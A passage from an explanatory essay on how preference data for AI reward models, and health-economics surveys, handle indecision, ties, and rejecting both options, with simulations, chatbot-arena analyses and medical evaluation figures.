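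Flanigan and Si call the low-stakes state indifference, but it differs slightly from indifference in the small-improvement test, because slightly improving one reply might still matter too little to settle the choice. Once the stakes are high enough, their formula for the chance of choosing A is the same as Rao and Kupper's, with a threshold that grows in proportion to the stakes.

### What happened when simulated people had to choose

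Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. Each simulated person had five priorities and compared candidates who differed on five matching features. A program chose the questions and estimated the person's weights from the answers, assuming the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of weights, with both thresholds at 0.25.

When undecided people answered as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the program's error was negligible. The researchers also tried three other ways of settling an undecided case:

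| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important priority that favored either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the program's choices were, judged by the person's true weights. Average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap. So the program usually made good choices but could make a very bad one.

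The learned weights were also less accurate than the average losses suggest, with errors between 14% and 24% of the maximum. When people went by one priority, the learned weight on that priority was too high by an average of 0.13, on a scale where all the weights sum to 1. This danger is realistic because some of the lay people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients settled hard cases by a single feature.

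A developer who only wants good decisions in typical cases might accept this, but a hospital has more reason to reject it if it publishes the weights as its physicians' values or worries about rare cases.

### Learning from the undecided answers

In a second set of simulations, people could report indecision, and the program treated those reports as evidence. Suppose A is better on independence, B is better on length of life, and the two advantages are equally large. With a conflict threshold of 0.4 and no random error, a report of conflict means that the weight on independence is between 0.43 and 2.33 times the weight on length of life. A forced choice of A would show only that the weight on independence is larger, so the ratio could be anything above 1.

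With both thresholds at 0.4, the researchers compared the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, after 100 questions:

| Treatment of indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Use the reports | 0.014 |
| Force a choice, with no distortion | 0.16 |
| Discard the undecided answers | 0.34 |

The program that used the reports got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. The forced-choice figure comes from favorable conditions, because the simulated people's answers exactly matched the program's assumptions, but those answers carried less information. Forced choice did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

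Discarding undecided answers wastes questions. It also biases the result, for a different reason in each state. Suppose a person barely cares about patients' drinking habits. Pairs that differ mainly in drinking habits will produce low-stakes answers, which are evidence that the weight is small. A program that discards them can't learn this from those pairs. Discarding conflicts leaves only answers in which one side happened to come out well ahead. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers will exaggerate the preference, as it did when dropping ties turned a difference of 1 into 1.47. More questions won't necessarily fix either problem. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error from discarding was still 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 when the program used the reports.

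Using separate buttons for low stakes and conflict, instead of a single one, made almost no difference to how fast the program learned. The program also did nearly as well when it had to learn the thresholds along with the weights. A single button may be enough for estimating weights, but a developer deciding what to do about a particular pair still needs to know why the expert could not choose.

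These results depend on favorable conditions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random error, and the program started with a list of the five relevant features. It also chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si expect that undecided answers might help less if the questions were chosen at random. A reward model that scores free text has no such list of features, so it could gain much less from undecided answers.

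### Draws in chatbot arenas

Public chatbot arenas record many undecided votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known one, where visitors type any question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 160,000 votes from three arena datasets covering text, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

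Arena ratings usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, so a draw lowers the higher rating and raises the lower one. Tang and colleagues tested this by skipping the update after every draw and then predicting each new vote, including draws, from the ratings so far. Predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The gains were small; for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% for a Bradley–Terry rating on the web-search data. Skipping the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

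Draws seemed to depend more on the question than on the models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A strong model and a weak one will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The gap between the two models' own ratings had little effect on the chance of a draw.

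Tang and colleagues found that discarding undecided answers helps, and Flanigan and Si found that it hurts, but these results don't conflict because each study compared discarding with a different alternative. Tang and colleagues compared it mainly with treating draws as evidence of equality, which is a poor assumption if draws mostly come from easy questions. Flanigan and Si compared it with a program that knew how the undecided answers arose. The arena result is also roughly what Davidson's model predicts, because in that model the decided votes are enough to recover the difference between two scores. A draw on the question about Paris still gives some information, though more about the question than about the models.

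Chatbot Arena has let voters choose "tie" or "both are bad", but Tang and colleagues' analysis counts both as the same kind of draw. A pair of excellent answers therefore affects the ratings in the same way as a pair of useless ones. Combining the votes also makes the link between draws and easy questions harder to interpret. "Both are bad" votes should be more common on hard questions, so they could hide a stronger link between easy questions and true ties.

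### Leaving some pairs unranked

After collecting the answers, a developer can also decline to rank options that people disagree about. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mctavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and ranks only those in different tiers. Options share a tier when the group doesn't agree enough to put one above the other, so they aren't necessarily equal.

The developer decides what share of people a ranking may overrule. Suppose seven of ten physicians prefer Reply A and three prefer Reply B. If the limit is 20%, the replies share a tier, because ranking A higher would overrule 30%. If the limit is 40%, A goes above B. With more than two replies, the method also puts replies in the same tier if they form a cycle in which enough people support each step. A missing answer can count as a possible objection, so that collecting it later can't reverse a published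 comparison.

The method shows how much disagreement an ordinary ranking can hide. When Kadekodi and colleagues applied it to 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi, they could produce a complete ranking only by letting some comparisons overrule as many as 48% of people. The tiers were also stable: in five datasets, dropping or reversing 10% of the individual preferences never reversed a comparison between tiers. With one standard method, such changes reversed up to 46% of the comparisons in a ranking of law schools.

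In a further test, the researchers trained a model on five people's labels to detect toxic chatbot conversations, then checked its predictions against the labels of 118 other people. The average error was 39.9% with tiered labels and 44.5% with a standard voting rule. The researchers removed every "unsure" answer before combining the labels, so the method accounted for disagreement between people but not for people who couldn't decide.

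Selective aggregation also needs many answers about the same options. With sparse data, all the options may end up in one tier, which doesn't overstate the evidence but isn't very useful for training. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method that estimates partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons.

### Abstaining to save effort

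The main objection to an abstention button is that people may press it to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this possibility, but their simulations don't include it. Survey researchers have good evidence that it happens. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analyzes nine experiments in household surveys. "No opinion" was most popular among people with less education, among those who put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make the opinions people gave less consistent over time, which suggests that some who chose "no opinion" did have an opinion.

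A tired physician with 80 pairs to review before lunch may abstain to save effort. Such abstentions could do more damage in Flanigan and Si's method than in one that discards them, because their program would count them as evidence that the reasons for the two replies were weak or nearly balanced.

There is also evidence that much indecision is real. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews for signs of it, such as going back and forth, hedging and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen interviews contained at least one sign, and eight contained signs in at least two of the three comparisons. The interviewees had no option to abstain, and agonizing aloud took more effort than simply picking a patient. People also don't always overuse the option when they have it. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who had a reason to reveal their preferences between gambles,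 rarely said "don't know".

One remedy is to follow every abstention with "Which would you pick if you had to?" Abstaining then no longer saves any work, and the developer still gets a forced answer. Suppose 36 of 100 physicians choose A, 24 choose B and 40 abstain. When asked the follow-up question, 32 of the 40 pick A and 8 pick B. The developer can report that A wins 68 to 32 when everyone has to choose, and that only 36 physicians chose A before the follow-up question, provided the dataset keeps the two kinds of answer separate. The follow-up answers may also be careless, and some physicians may stop abstaining to avoid the extra question.

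Developers can do more with an abstention if they ask the expert for a reason. A short list of reasons could include "equally good", "strong reasons on both sides", "a fact is missing", "both unacceptable" and "outside my expertise". The developer can then improve a question that lacks a fact, or send it to a different physician if the first lacked the expertise. But if only those who abstain have to give a reason, the quickest way to finish is to pick an answer at random. Asking for a reason after a random sample of all answers, including ordinary choices, removes that incentive and takes only a little more time.

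Developers can also measure lazy abstention by adding a few pairs in which one reply is a copy of the other with an obvious error added. A competent physician who reads both has no good reason to abstain on these. If a physician often does, or abstains more as the session goes on regardless of the question, the developer should shorten the session before interpreting the abstentions. Abstentions that cluster on the same pairs across many physicians are more likely to reflect something about those pairs. A follow-up choice can't provide this check, because a careless physician can answer that at random too. A sensible design for a small panel of experts is a single abstention button, a few check pairs, and a follow-up that asks for both a reason and a choice on a sample of the answers.

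## When both options are unacceptable

An abstention button doesn't help an expert who can choose between two answers but would accept neither. MedArena, a website where clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous language models, has a separate "Prefer Neither" button for this, alongside A, B and "Tie". *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician's comment on two answers about an image of brain tissue: "Both are wrong." Model A reported signs of a herpes infection that weren't there, and Model B was "way off" because it identified the tissue as liver. The clinician seems to have thought B's answer was worse, so a forced choice would probably have recorded a win for A, just as if A had made the right diagnosis.

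An expert's acceptability threshold is the level of quality below which they would reject an answer even if it were the best one shown. Suppose one reply tells the dabigatran patient to stop the drug 10 days before the colonoscopy, and the other says 30 days. Both fall below the physician's threshold because they leave the patient unprotected against a stroke for far too long. The physician still has no doubt that 30 days is worse, so the replies are neither tied nor incomparable. Conversely, a physician may be unable to rank a thorough reply against a clear one even though both are fit to send.

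### Giving rejection a score of zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every answer shown and training the reward model on those rejections. They take the idea from discrete choice theory, a branch of economics in which rejecting everything on offer is called the outside option. The theory assumes that a person attaches a utility to each option and picks the option with the highest. Each utility has a fixed part and a random part:

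utility of an answer = q + noise
utility of rejecting both = c + noise

Here q is the quality of the answer, c is the acceptability threshold, and the noise is whatever varies from one judgment to the next. Rho and Lee assume that the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. This assumption simplifies the mathematics. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains, the difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic curve, so with two answers and no outside option the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

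With the outside option, the probability of choosing A is

exp(q(A)) / (exp(c) + exp(q(A)) + exp(q(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(c), and writing r for q − c, gives

When an expert can choose A, choose B, or reject both, the probabilities of the three responses are as follows, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options:
P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
P(B) = exp(r(B)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
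P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The 1 in each formula is exp(0), because rejection now has a score of exactly zero. An answer with a positive score is above the threshold, and an answer with a negative score is below it. Forced choices couldn't distinguish scores of 2 and 1 from scores of −5 and −6, but the new formulas can:

| Scores of A and B | Forced choice | With the outside option |
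|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | A 73%, B 27% | A 66.5%, B 24.5%, reject both 9.0% |
| −5 and −6 | A 73%, B 27% | A 0.7%, B 0.2%, reject both 99.1% |

A developer can also work backward from the answers to the scores. A's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to the share of rejections. In the first row, that is ln(66.5 / 9.0), or 2.

The second row also shows a drawback of letting physicians reject both options. Out of 1,000 physicians, about seven would choose A, two would choose B and the rest would reject both, so the developer would have only about nine choices from which to learn that A is less bad. A forced choice would split the same physicians about 731 to 269. If an AI system still writes mostly bad answers, the developer needs to know which ones are less bad in order to improve it. Rho and Lee advise improving such a system first, for example by training it on good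 answers. They also think ordinary comparisons may be enough when annotators hardly ever reject anything.

### Where the threshold lies

Rho and Lee let the threshold c differ from prompt to prompt. People tolerate small errors in a creative text that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. The reward model learns only r, the distance between an answer and the threshold for its prompt. If a poem and a reply about a blood thinner both score 1, they have the same odds of acceptance when shown alone, but they may not be equally good.

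The assumption of independent noise is harder to defend. It gives each reply on the screen a separate random chance of beating the outside option, even when two replies are identical. Physicians would accept a reply with a score of 0 half the time if they saw it alone. If the screen shows that reply and an exact copy, the model predicts that they will reject both a third of the time. But a physician who rejects a reply will also reject its copy, so the true rate stays at a half. A reward model fitted to such pairs would score the reply at −0.69 and classify it as unacceptable, although physicians accept it as often as they reject it.

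When physicians compare two replies from the same AI system, the replies often share a flaw, such as a missing warning about strokes. Rho and Lee consider independence an acceptable approximation in their setting, but say that tasks with more closely related answers would need a richer model of the noise.

A threshold can also move over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that chose one answer showed no trend.

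The rise in rejections remained when the researchers compared voters' later votes with their own earlier ones, and when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Changes in who voted or harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain most of it. Voters may have raised their standards, or they may have become better at noticing flaws. Either would lead to more rejections, so the votes don't distinguish between them.

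These voters were members of the public, but experts' thresholds can move too, as the eye specialists' cut-off for plus disease did between 2007 and 2016. A rejection from January may therefore not mean the same thing as one from December. Developers can correct for this by keeping some unchanged pairs in use throughout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

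### Selecting the best of many bad answers

A missing threshold matters most when a system uses the reward model to decide what a user sees. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N answers to a prompt and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest. A reward model trained on forced choices provides no basis for withholding that answer, however bad it is.

With a zero on the scale, the system can withhold an answer that scores below it. But reward models make mistakes, and picking the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high. Rho and Lee call it a false acceptance when the top answer scores above zero but is in fact unacceptable. Suppose a system never writes an acceptable reply about dabigatran, and the reward model mistakenly gives 5% of its replies a positive score. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad reply passes is 1 − 0.95^N:

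| Replies generated (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false acceptance | 5% | 19% | 56% | 81% |

Generating more answers is less risky on easy prompts, because a good answer will often outscore the bad ones. On hard prompts there may be no good answer, and each extra bad one adds another chance of a mistake.

Rho and Lee therefore raise the bar as N grows. They first collect scores for many answers to hard prompts. If F(s) is the share of those answers that score s or less, they choose the bar τ so that

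F(τ)^N = F(0).

In the dabigatran example, F(0) is 0.95. For 32 replies, F(τ) has to be 0.9984, so a reply must score higher than 99.84% of the bad ones. The chance that any of 32 bad replies passes is then back to 5%. In the full method, the system generates answers in batches, compares the best one so far with the bar after each batch, and stops as soon as one passes. If none does, it can decline to answer or refer the question to a person.

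### A test on movie reviews

To test the method, Rho and Lee trained a small language model to write positive movie reviews and had it continue the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, and anything above zero counted as acceptable. A program simulated the annotators. For each pair of continuations, it added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a zero that stood for the outside option, then recorded the highest of the three as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

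On new prompts, best-of-N selection produced 104 false acceptances when N was 1 and 210 when N was 32. The researchers then compared the second result with two versions of their own method, each of which generated up to two batches of 16:

| | Best of 32, bar at zero | Batches, bar at zero | Batches, raised bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers approved | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Unacceptable answers turned down | 177 | 192 | 336 |
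| Acceptable answers approved | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable answers turned down | 74 | 73 | 548 |

The raised bar cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also lowered the share of acceptable answers that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%. For every false acceptance it avoided, the system turned down about three additional acceptable answers. A hospital might accept that if a nurse handles the questions the system declines to answer, but users of a writing assistant would find it very annoying.

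The middle column shows that the reduction in false acceptances came from raising the bar. With the bar at zero, the batch method was over 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32 but made slightly more false acceptances. The outside option set the bar's zero point, but a developer might find that point in other ways, such as by having experts label a few hundred answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Rho and Lee didn't compare their reward model with one trained on forced choices and calibrated in this way.

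The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can recover a known threshold from noisy choices, and that selecting among many answers magnifies the model's mistakes. It provides very little evidence about experts. The program generated its choices with the same formula that the reward model is based on, so the results can't show whether physicians' choices fit that formula. The threshold was also zero for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test prompt-specific thresholds. Positive sentiment is a single quality that software can recognize from the wording, whereas noticing a missing stroke warning takes medical knowledge.

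However, the simulated annotators were much less reliable than a competent expert should be. The noise was so large compared with the scores that they would reject a pair with the lowest possible scores only 58% of the time, and a pair with the highest 16% of the time. If physicians apply a threshold more consistently, a reward model might need fewer of their judgments to find it.

### How datasets record a rejection

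Datasets have for some time let annotators reject both responses, but those rejections have been left out of training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. Annotators could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that "neither response is valid". They couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The researchers excluded the "neither" answers from the preference data.

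The instructions reserved that label for responses so bad that "trying to identify a winner is pointless". A physician following them wouldn't use it for the replies that say 10 and 30 days, because one is plainly less dangerous. So the label doesn't cover pairs that an expert can rank but would reject. Telling experts to reject both answers whenever neither is fit to send would cover those pairs.

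Excluding all rejections does little harm if the developer only wants a ranking, but it removes the zero that marks the threshold of acceptability. Excluding only some rejections shifts the scores relative to that threshold, so Rho and Lee warn developers not to balance their data by changing the proportion of rejections. If a developer discards half of the rejections at random, every answer's score rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and some answers below the threshold will appear to be above it.

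An outside option also leaves two gaps. Someone who rejects both answers doesn't record which is worse, and someone who picks A doesn't record whether B would have been acceptable too. Annotators can fill both gaps by labeling each answer acceptable or unacceptable as well as comparing the two. In Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, annotators compared two answers for safety and labeled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgments to train a separate model to score harm, with unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

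| Expert's judgment | Forced choice | Outside option | Comparison and a label on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, and both are acceptable | A | A | A; both acceptable |
| A is better, and only A is acceptable | A | A | A; only A acceptable |
| A is better, and neither is acceptable | A | Reject both | A; neither acceptable |

Labels can also keep pairs of bad answers out of the training data. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 2026) worked with seven scholars to train a language model on principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. The scholars looked at responses from three models side by side and marked each one "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If none was good enough, they could write or edit one. The researchers then made 5,386 pairs, each matching an approved response with an unacceptable one. The preferred response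 in each pair had therefore met the scholars' standard, whereas in ordinary comparison data it may only have been the less bad of the two.

Developers who want to keep a simple comparison can make one of the two answers a fixed reference. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, consider this for systems that answer search queries. They point out that comparing a system's response with earlier responses can't show that the system "is failing completely", because both may be bad, and that such comparisons create "nothing but noise". The claim about noise is too strong for experts who can tell a bad answer from a worse one, but a fixed reference does provide the missing threshold. If physicians agree on a reply that is only just acceptable, any reply they consider worse falls below the threshold. But somebody has to find or write a suitable reference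 for each question.

### How often experts reject both answers

Sencar and colleagues also measured how often experts found neither answer acceptable. Three senior scholars compared responses from pairs of models to 150 new questions. They could choose either response, "Tie" for two responses of similarly high quality, or "Both Fail" if neither was adequate or both had critical errors. The three models were a baseline, a version trained on the scholars' example responses, and a version trained on both the examples and the preference pairs.

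| Models compared | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and examples plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Examples and examples plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The scholars rejected both responses in about one in six judgments. In the last comparison, the share of "Both Fail" judgments was twice the gap between the two models. A forced choice would have counted each of those failures as a win for one of the models.

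The scholars often disagreed about individual questions, with a kappa of only 0.142 across the four answers, and some used "Both Fail" much more than others. The rate of "Both Fail" also depended on who wrote the questions, ranging from 6.7% to 30.2%. These figures reflect three people's thresholds on 150 questions about one ethical framework, so they are weak evidence of how often physicians would reject both replies.

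Medical studies often report how often each model's answers fail, and both answers in a pair can't fail more often than the better model's answers do. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to 150 questions about respiratory health were clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Gemini and Grok could therefore both have failed on 0% to 18.7% of the questions. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 5%, but it is probably higher because both tend to struggle with difficult questions. The upper limit is higher for the older chatbots in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), where physicians found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers from four chatbots.

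For some tasks, nearly every pair may consist of two failures. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons from more than 700 clinicians, who also scored answers from −2 to 2 on harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. Of 1,226 answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% failed on at least one criterion. If each answer appeared in only one pair, the 10.1% that passed could have appeared in at most 20.2% of the pairs, so both answers failed in at least 79.8%.

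The model that clinicians preferred most across all tasks failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while the second most preferred failed in 7.2%. The models faced different mixes of questions, so this doesn't prove that the first was more dangerous. In the comparisons for which Elhassan and colleagues had both preferences and harmlessness scores, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored lower on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time. A model can therefore win many comparisons judged by careful clinicians and still give answers that they would not want a patient to receive.

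## What health research shows about refusing both options

Patients can refuse treatment, so researchers who survey them have long had to decide whether to let them refuse in the survey too. Many use a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose among described options. A researcher might describe two weight-loss programs by their cost, expected weight loss and class size, and ask which program the person would choose. The next question changes the details. After enough questions, the researcher can estimate from the choices how much people value each feature.

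The statistics resemble those of a reward model, except that a program's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose €100 of cost lowers a score by 0.97 and 10 kg of expected weight loss raises it by 0.75. People would then pay about 0.75 / 0.97 × €100, or €77, for the 10 kg. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. Adding the same number to every program's score wouldn't change it, and it doesn't show whether anyone would join either program.

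### Whether to offer an opt-out

Health researchers call the outside option an opt-out. The main argument for offering one is that when people can decline a program in real life, forced answers include choices they would never make. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, cite earlier findings that when forced to choose, people who would rather opt out tend to pick at random or take the safest option. Without an opt-out, researchers also can't estimate how many people would take part.

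The argument against letting people refuse both programs is that each refusal uses up a question without showing how the person weighs cost against weight loss. That is acceptable if neither program appealed to them, but people also opt out to avoid a difficult choice. Efficient survey designs can make this more common because they favor pairs of nearly balanced options, which are the hardest to choose between.

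Refusing both options sometimes makes no sense. *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?* describes a survey in which people in the UK decided which of two illnesses should get a new treatment when the health service could afford only one. Answering "neither" would have meant withholding both treatments even though the health service could pay for one, so the researchers didn't offer that answer.

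Opt-outs are more common in some fields than in others. More than half of the studies covered by *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* offered an opt-out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, found an opt-out in only 2 of 18 studies.

### Diabetes patients and blood donors

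Veldwijk and colleagues measured the difference an opt-out makes by asking 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programs. The programs differed in their menu schedule, exercise schedule, group size, expected weight loss and cost. Each patient answered nine questions with an opt-out and the same nine without, and the researchers varied which set came first.

When patients could opt out, they did so in 46% of their answers on average. Of these patients, 21.4% always opted out and 22.8% never did.

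| | Forced choice | With an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each €100 of cost | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| Weight on each 10 kg of expected weight loss | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Would pay per year for a general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one | €44 | €19 |
| Would pay per year for individual sessions instead of groups of ten | €114 | €134 |
| Would pay per year for 10 kg of extra weight loss | €77 | €98 |

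Of the three amounts, only the one for the exercise schedule differed significantly between formats. A clinic using the forced answers would overestimate what patients would pay to avoid a flexible schedule, which relies mostly on the patient's own ideas. Two smaller preferences also depended on the format. Patients significantly favored groups of five only when forced to choose, and a schedule tailored by a coach only when they could opt out. In both formats, cost mattered most, followed by weight loss, group size and exercise schedule.

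Patients who could opt out in the first half of the survey did so more often than those given that option in the second half, and less educated patients opted out more than others. Veldwijk and colleagues infer that some people opted out because the questions were hard, and that practice with forced choices helped. That is plausible, but they didn't ask patients why they opted out, and nine forced choices may also have led patients to compare programs rather than consider whether they wanted one.

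The opt-out rate also doesn't predict real behavior very well. Earlier in the questionnaire, 53.6% of patients had said they would probably or certainly not join any lifestyle program. Most of them must have chosen a program at least once when they could have refused, perhaps because the question asked them to imagine that their doctor had recommended it.

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) asked 477 blood donors in China to choose between packages of incentives, such as a health examination, a gift, or a promise that family members could receive blood in the future. After each forced choice, donors could keep the package they had picked or opt out. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* reports no significant difference between estimates from the forced choices and estimates from the choices that allowed opting out.

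These donors had little desire to refuse. All of them had given blood in the past year, and the researchers recruited them at donation sites. The opt-out had a score of −9.82, which for a donor with average preferences means odds of about 18,000 to 1 against refusing an average package. The format also made the two sets of estimates similar. The second question kept each donor's first choice and only added the chance to reject it, so the two datasets are nearly identical if hardly anyone rejects it.

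### When the weights survive

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate which features people prefer from how many people would accept any option. Suppose that when 1,000 patients are forced to choose, 730 pick Program A and 270 pick Program B, but some would refuse both if they could. If the refusals come from both groups in proportion, the remaining answers still split 73 to 27 and the estimated feature weights are the same, whether 10 patients would refuse or 600. But the clinic would get 990 participants in the first case and 400 in the second.

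The weights should therefore stay about the same when the people who refuse have similar tastes to those who don't. This seems to have been roughly true of the diabetes patients, because leaving out everyone who always refused did not notably change the results. It would be false if, for example, many people refused two injected drugs because they hate needles. If forced to choose, they might pick the cheaper drug, which would make price look more important than it is to the people who would take either one.

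Predicted uptake can still mislead, even when the weights are sound. Wang, Zhai and colleagues estimate an "uptake" of 80.3% for a package that lets family members as well as the donor receive blood later. This is the share of donors expected to prefer the new package to the current one, so 50% would mean no improvement. It doesn't predict how many people will give blood.

Forced choice remains common. Sun and Xu (2026), in *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms*, used it to study what Chinese adults would pay for online consultations. They argue that users must often choose between available services, and that the relative importance of features is usually similar whether or not people can refuse both options. The second argument is a good reason to use forced choice for ranking features. But Sun and Xu also describe users' reluctance to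 pay as an obstacle for these platforms, and forced answers can't show how many people would rather buy neither option.

### Asking for a choice first and acceptance second

A dual-response design gets both kinds of information by asking respondents to pick A or B, and then asking whether they would accept that option or would rather have neither. The blood-donor study used this format, and so did *Preventing rheumatoid arthritis*. In the latter, participants learned that 60 in 100 people like them would develop the disease within five years, then chose between two preventive treatments, and then between their preferred treatment and none.

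An option to refuse both choices also suits people who decide on behalf of others. In *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, people who worked in health care picked which of two ways of assessing health apps they would recommend to their organization. They then chose between that recommendation and advising against any assessment. The researchers offered the opt-out second because people might otherwise use it to save effort.

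The order matters because people must compare the options before they can refuse both. The first answer shows which features people prefer, and the second shows whether the better option is good enough. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend this design, but their study didn't test it because patients answered the forced and unforced questions in separate blocks of nine.

A respondent in a hurry can still pick at random and then refuse. The second question may also encourage refusal, according to *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*, which reports a proposal to ask the two questions at different times.

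For a physician reviewing AI replies, the second question could be "Would you send this one?" The physician would pick the dabigatran reply that gives 10 days over the one that gives 30, and then answer no.

### Why the value of health needs a zero

Asking whether someone would accept an option sets a zero for one decision. Health economists need a zero that stands for being dead, because they compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They measure both effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated by multiplying the time a person spends in a state of health by the value of that state. Full health has a value of 1, so ten years in a state valued at 0.6 count as six QALYs. A state has a negative value if people consider it worse than being dead.

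The health states usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states.

Choices between states can put them in order and show how far apart they are relative to one another, but not where death belongs. Suppose the choices give full health a score of 0, moderate pain −2 and severe pain −4. The value of each state depends on the score of being dead:

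| | If being dead scores −5 | If being dead scores −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of moderate pain | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Value of severe pain | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| QALYs from ten years of moderate instead of severe pain | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| QALYs from ten more years of life in severe pain | 2.0 | −3.3 |

People would make the same choice between any two health states in both columns. But extending the life of someone in severe pain is worthwhile in one column and harmful in the other.

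### The time trade-off

The usual way to find the missing zero is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Take a person who imagines living for ten years with moderate pain and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the two lives seem equally good. With the order of questions described in *Time to tweak the TTO*, the interview might go like this:

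| Years in full health offered | The person prefers | What this shows about the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full health | Below 1 |
| 0 (immediate death) | Ten years with the pain | Above 0 |
| 5 | Ten years with the pain | Above 0.5 |
| 6 | Ten years with the pain | Above 0.6 |
| 7 | Full health | Below 0.7 |
| 6.5 | Neither, they are about the same | 0.65 |

The value is the number of healthy years divided by ten.

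If the person answers the second question by choosing death, the state is worse than dead and there are no healthy years left to give up. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, solve this by adding ten healthy years to the start of the longer life. The person then compares ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state with a shorter life in full health. If the two seem equal when the shorter life lasts six years, the ten bad years have canceled out four good ones, and the value is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4. Someone who would give up all ten added years gives the state the lowest possible value, −1.

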